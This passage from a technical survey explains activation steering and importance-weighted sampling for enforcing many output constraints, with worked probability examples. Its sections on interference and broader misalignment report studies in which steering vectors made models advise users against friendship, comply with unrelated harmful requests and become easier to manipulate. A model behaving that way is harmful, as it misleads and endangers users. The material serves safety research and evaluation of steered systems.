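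Hahm and colleagues then added a steering vector for one habit and measured how often the other appeared. For three characters, it appeared in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers. For Ducky, a vector for a style of explanation made the model advise users against friendship. The same vectors had no such effect on a copy of the model that had not been trained on the documents.

Projecting the second habit's direction out of the vector did not fix this, and the habit still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. The later layers evidently link the two habits in a way that a single shared direction does not capture. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they are the highest from a search over many layers and strengths, and each is probably based on only ten questions.

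Steering a model toward a harmless style could make it break a seemingly unrelated rule. This risk should grow with the number of vectors, but there is little evidence on steering with many at once.

| Study | Behaviors in the main tests | Most steered at once |
|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak | 50 | 1 |
| Hahm and colleagues | 6 | 1 |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 | 3 |
| Wicaksana and colleagues | 7 | 4 |
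| Ghasemi and colleagues | 10 | 5 |

None of them came close to the 20 constraints of the running example.

### Lost attention

Steering can also make a model overlook parts of its prompt. To write a token, each attention head, one of many small units in a layer, compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for every earlier token. Tokens with higher scores get more attention. Some methods steer by adding a vector r, with strength λ, to the query. This changes the score of token j by

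λ (r · kⱼ) / √d,

where kⱼ is the token's key and d is here the length of the query. An equal change for every token would have no effect, because attention depends only on differences between scores. In practice, tokens whose keys align with r gain attention and others lose it.

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that fewer than 30 tokens in a context of about 250 typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often drew attention away from these tokens. In one case, a steered model wrote that a math problem did not give the price of a pizza, although it did.

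SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), a method from Luo and colleagues, removes only the parts of the steering vector that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, and only in the 20% of heads most at risk. It allows other shifts in attention because preventing all of them would also prevent the steering.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness score | Instructions followed | Math problems solved |
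|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 26.2% | 75.2% |
| Vector added to the layer's activation | 76.8 | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Vector added to the queries | 66.1 | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 25.0% | 66.6% |

*The last two columns are averages over four steered behaviors, of which truthfulness is one.*

The drop in instructions followed is the most worrying result for a long list of rules, because a vector that helps with one rule can make the model neglect the others. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, since Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered best without regard to the damage. SKOP also lost less compliance on long inputs. With a vector for putting the answer in quotation marks, compliance fell from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000 under ordinary query steering, and from 84.6% to 71.6% under SKOP.

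These tests steered one behavior at a time. The method is also not easy to apply to vectors added to the layer's activation, which change the queries, keys and much else at once.

### Broader misalignment

Steering for a narrow purpose can make a model less safe in general. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built vectors from the difference between a base model and a copy trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Adding these vectors to the base model led it to comply with harmful requests unrelated to code. Across six models, the share of coherent harmful answers on one safety test rose from under 3% to between 11% and 58%.

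Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect. The effect also depended on the steering strength and the layer. Very strong steering reduced the share of harmful answers, but only because the text stopped making sense.

Steering vectors with harmless aims can also make a model less safe. Cao and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which steering toward structured formats such as JSON made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. Testing the unmodified model would not reveal such problems, so Cao and colleagues recommend safety tests of the steering that a system uses.

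### Correcting the skew with weights

Even when steering works as intended, redrawing from the steered model skews the output, as it does with GUARD's trained copy. Valid answers appear in proportion to s(y), the steered model's probability of writing answer y, instead of the base probability p(y). These proportions match only if steering changes the probability of every valid answer by the same factor. That is unlikely. For example, a brevity vector favors shorter text even among answers that are already short enough.

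In the first section's example, the model gave valid answer A a probability of 0.4, valid answer B 0.1, and invalid answers 0.5. Suppose steering changes these to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The acceptance rate rises from 50% to 90%, but A and B are now equally likely, when A should be four times as likely as B.

Importance sampling corrects this, as in the section on particles, with the steered model as the proposal. The system checks every constraint on each draft and gives a valid draft the weight w(y) = p(y)/s(y), which cancels steering's effect on its probability. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.4/0.45 = 0.89 and B gets 0.1/0.45 = 0.22, which restores the ratio of four to one.

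Choosing among a limited number of drafts by weight still leaves some skew. If the system knows an upper limit W on the weights, it can remove the skew by instead accepting each valid draft with probability w(y)/W. With W = 0.89, it accepts every A and a quarter of the B's, and needs 1.8 drafts on average. Unsteered redrawing needs 2, so removing the skew eliminates most of steering's apparent saving. For long text, a useful W is rarely available.

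The system already has s(y) from generating the draft, but computing p(y) for the weights takes a second pass, in which the unsteered model scores all the tokens of the finished text in parallel. Only valid drafts need this pass, because the others have a weight of zero. The steered model must also be able to write every valid answer that the base model can, so sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens can break the correction.

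### Eight drafts instead of 87

If steering raises the pass rate of each constraint in the running example from 0.8 to 0.9, the acceptance rate rises from 0.8²⁰ to 0.9²⁰, or from 1.2% to 12.2%. The average number of drafts falls from about 87 to about 8. Steering also works in the global version, where checkers can only run on a complete answer.

Steering has not raised 20 pass rates together in any published test, and interference could easily undo the gain. If steering raises ten of the rates to 0.9 but lowers the other ten to 0.7, the system needs about 102 drafts, more than it needs without steering.

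Faithful output takes more drafts because the weights are uneven. The logarithm of a draft's weight is a sum with one term per token. If the terms vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 (about a 5% change in the weight), the sum over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Weights then commonly differ by a factor of five or more, and the effective sample size is about 8% of the number of valid drafts.

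| Random variation per token | Steered drafts per effective sample |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 2% | 12 |
| 5% | 100 |
| 10% | about 180,000 |

At 5%, the corrected method already needs more drafts than plain redrawing. Steering therefore saves computation on long, faithful answers only if it changes the model's word choice very evenly.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used such weights in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, not to enforce rules. They steered the model toward these rare answers and averaged the weights of the drafts that contained them. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer drafts. An operator could estimate a small Z in the same way.

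Stronger steering produced the rare behavior more often but moved the drafts further from the original model. To reduce this mismatch, Angell and colleagues mixed the steered and unsteered probabilities at each token, and they steered only the start of the answer before switching back to the original model. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under both models, so they add nothing to the mismatch. With 5% variation per token, steering only the first 50 of 1,000 tokens would raise the number of drafts needed by 13%. Steering only the start suits rules where the opening largely determines whether the rest complies, such as a persona or a language, but does little for a rule about the last paragraph.

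The settings also need tuning. Angell and colleagues chose the strength, mixture and switching point with an automatic search on a tenth of their test questions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids this tuning by sampling from the original model throughout and shifting the sampling budget toward promising partial outputs, much as particle methods do.

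Steering helps less in the local version of the running example. Without steering, redrawing failed paragraphs one at a time takes 25 paragraph draws on average. If steering raised every pass rate to 0.9, the average would fall to about 22, but each paragraph would need its own steering weight.
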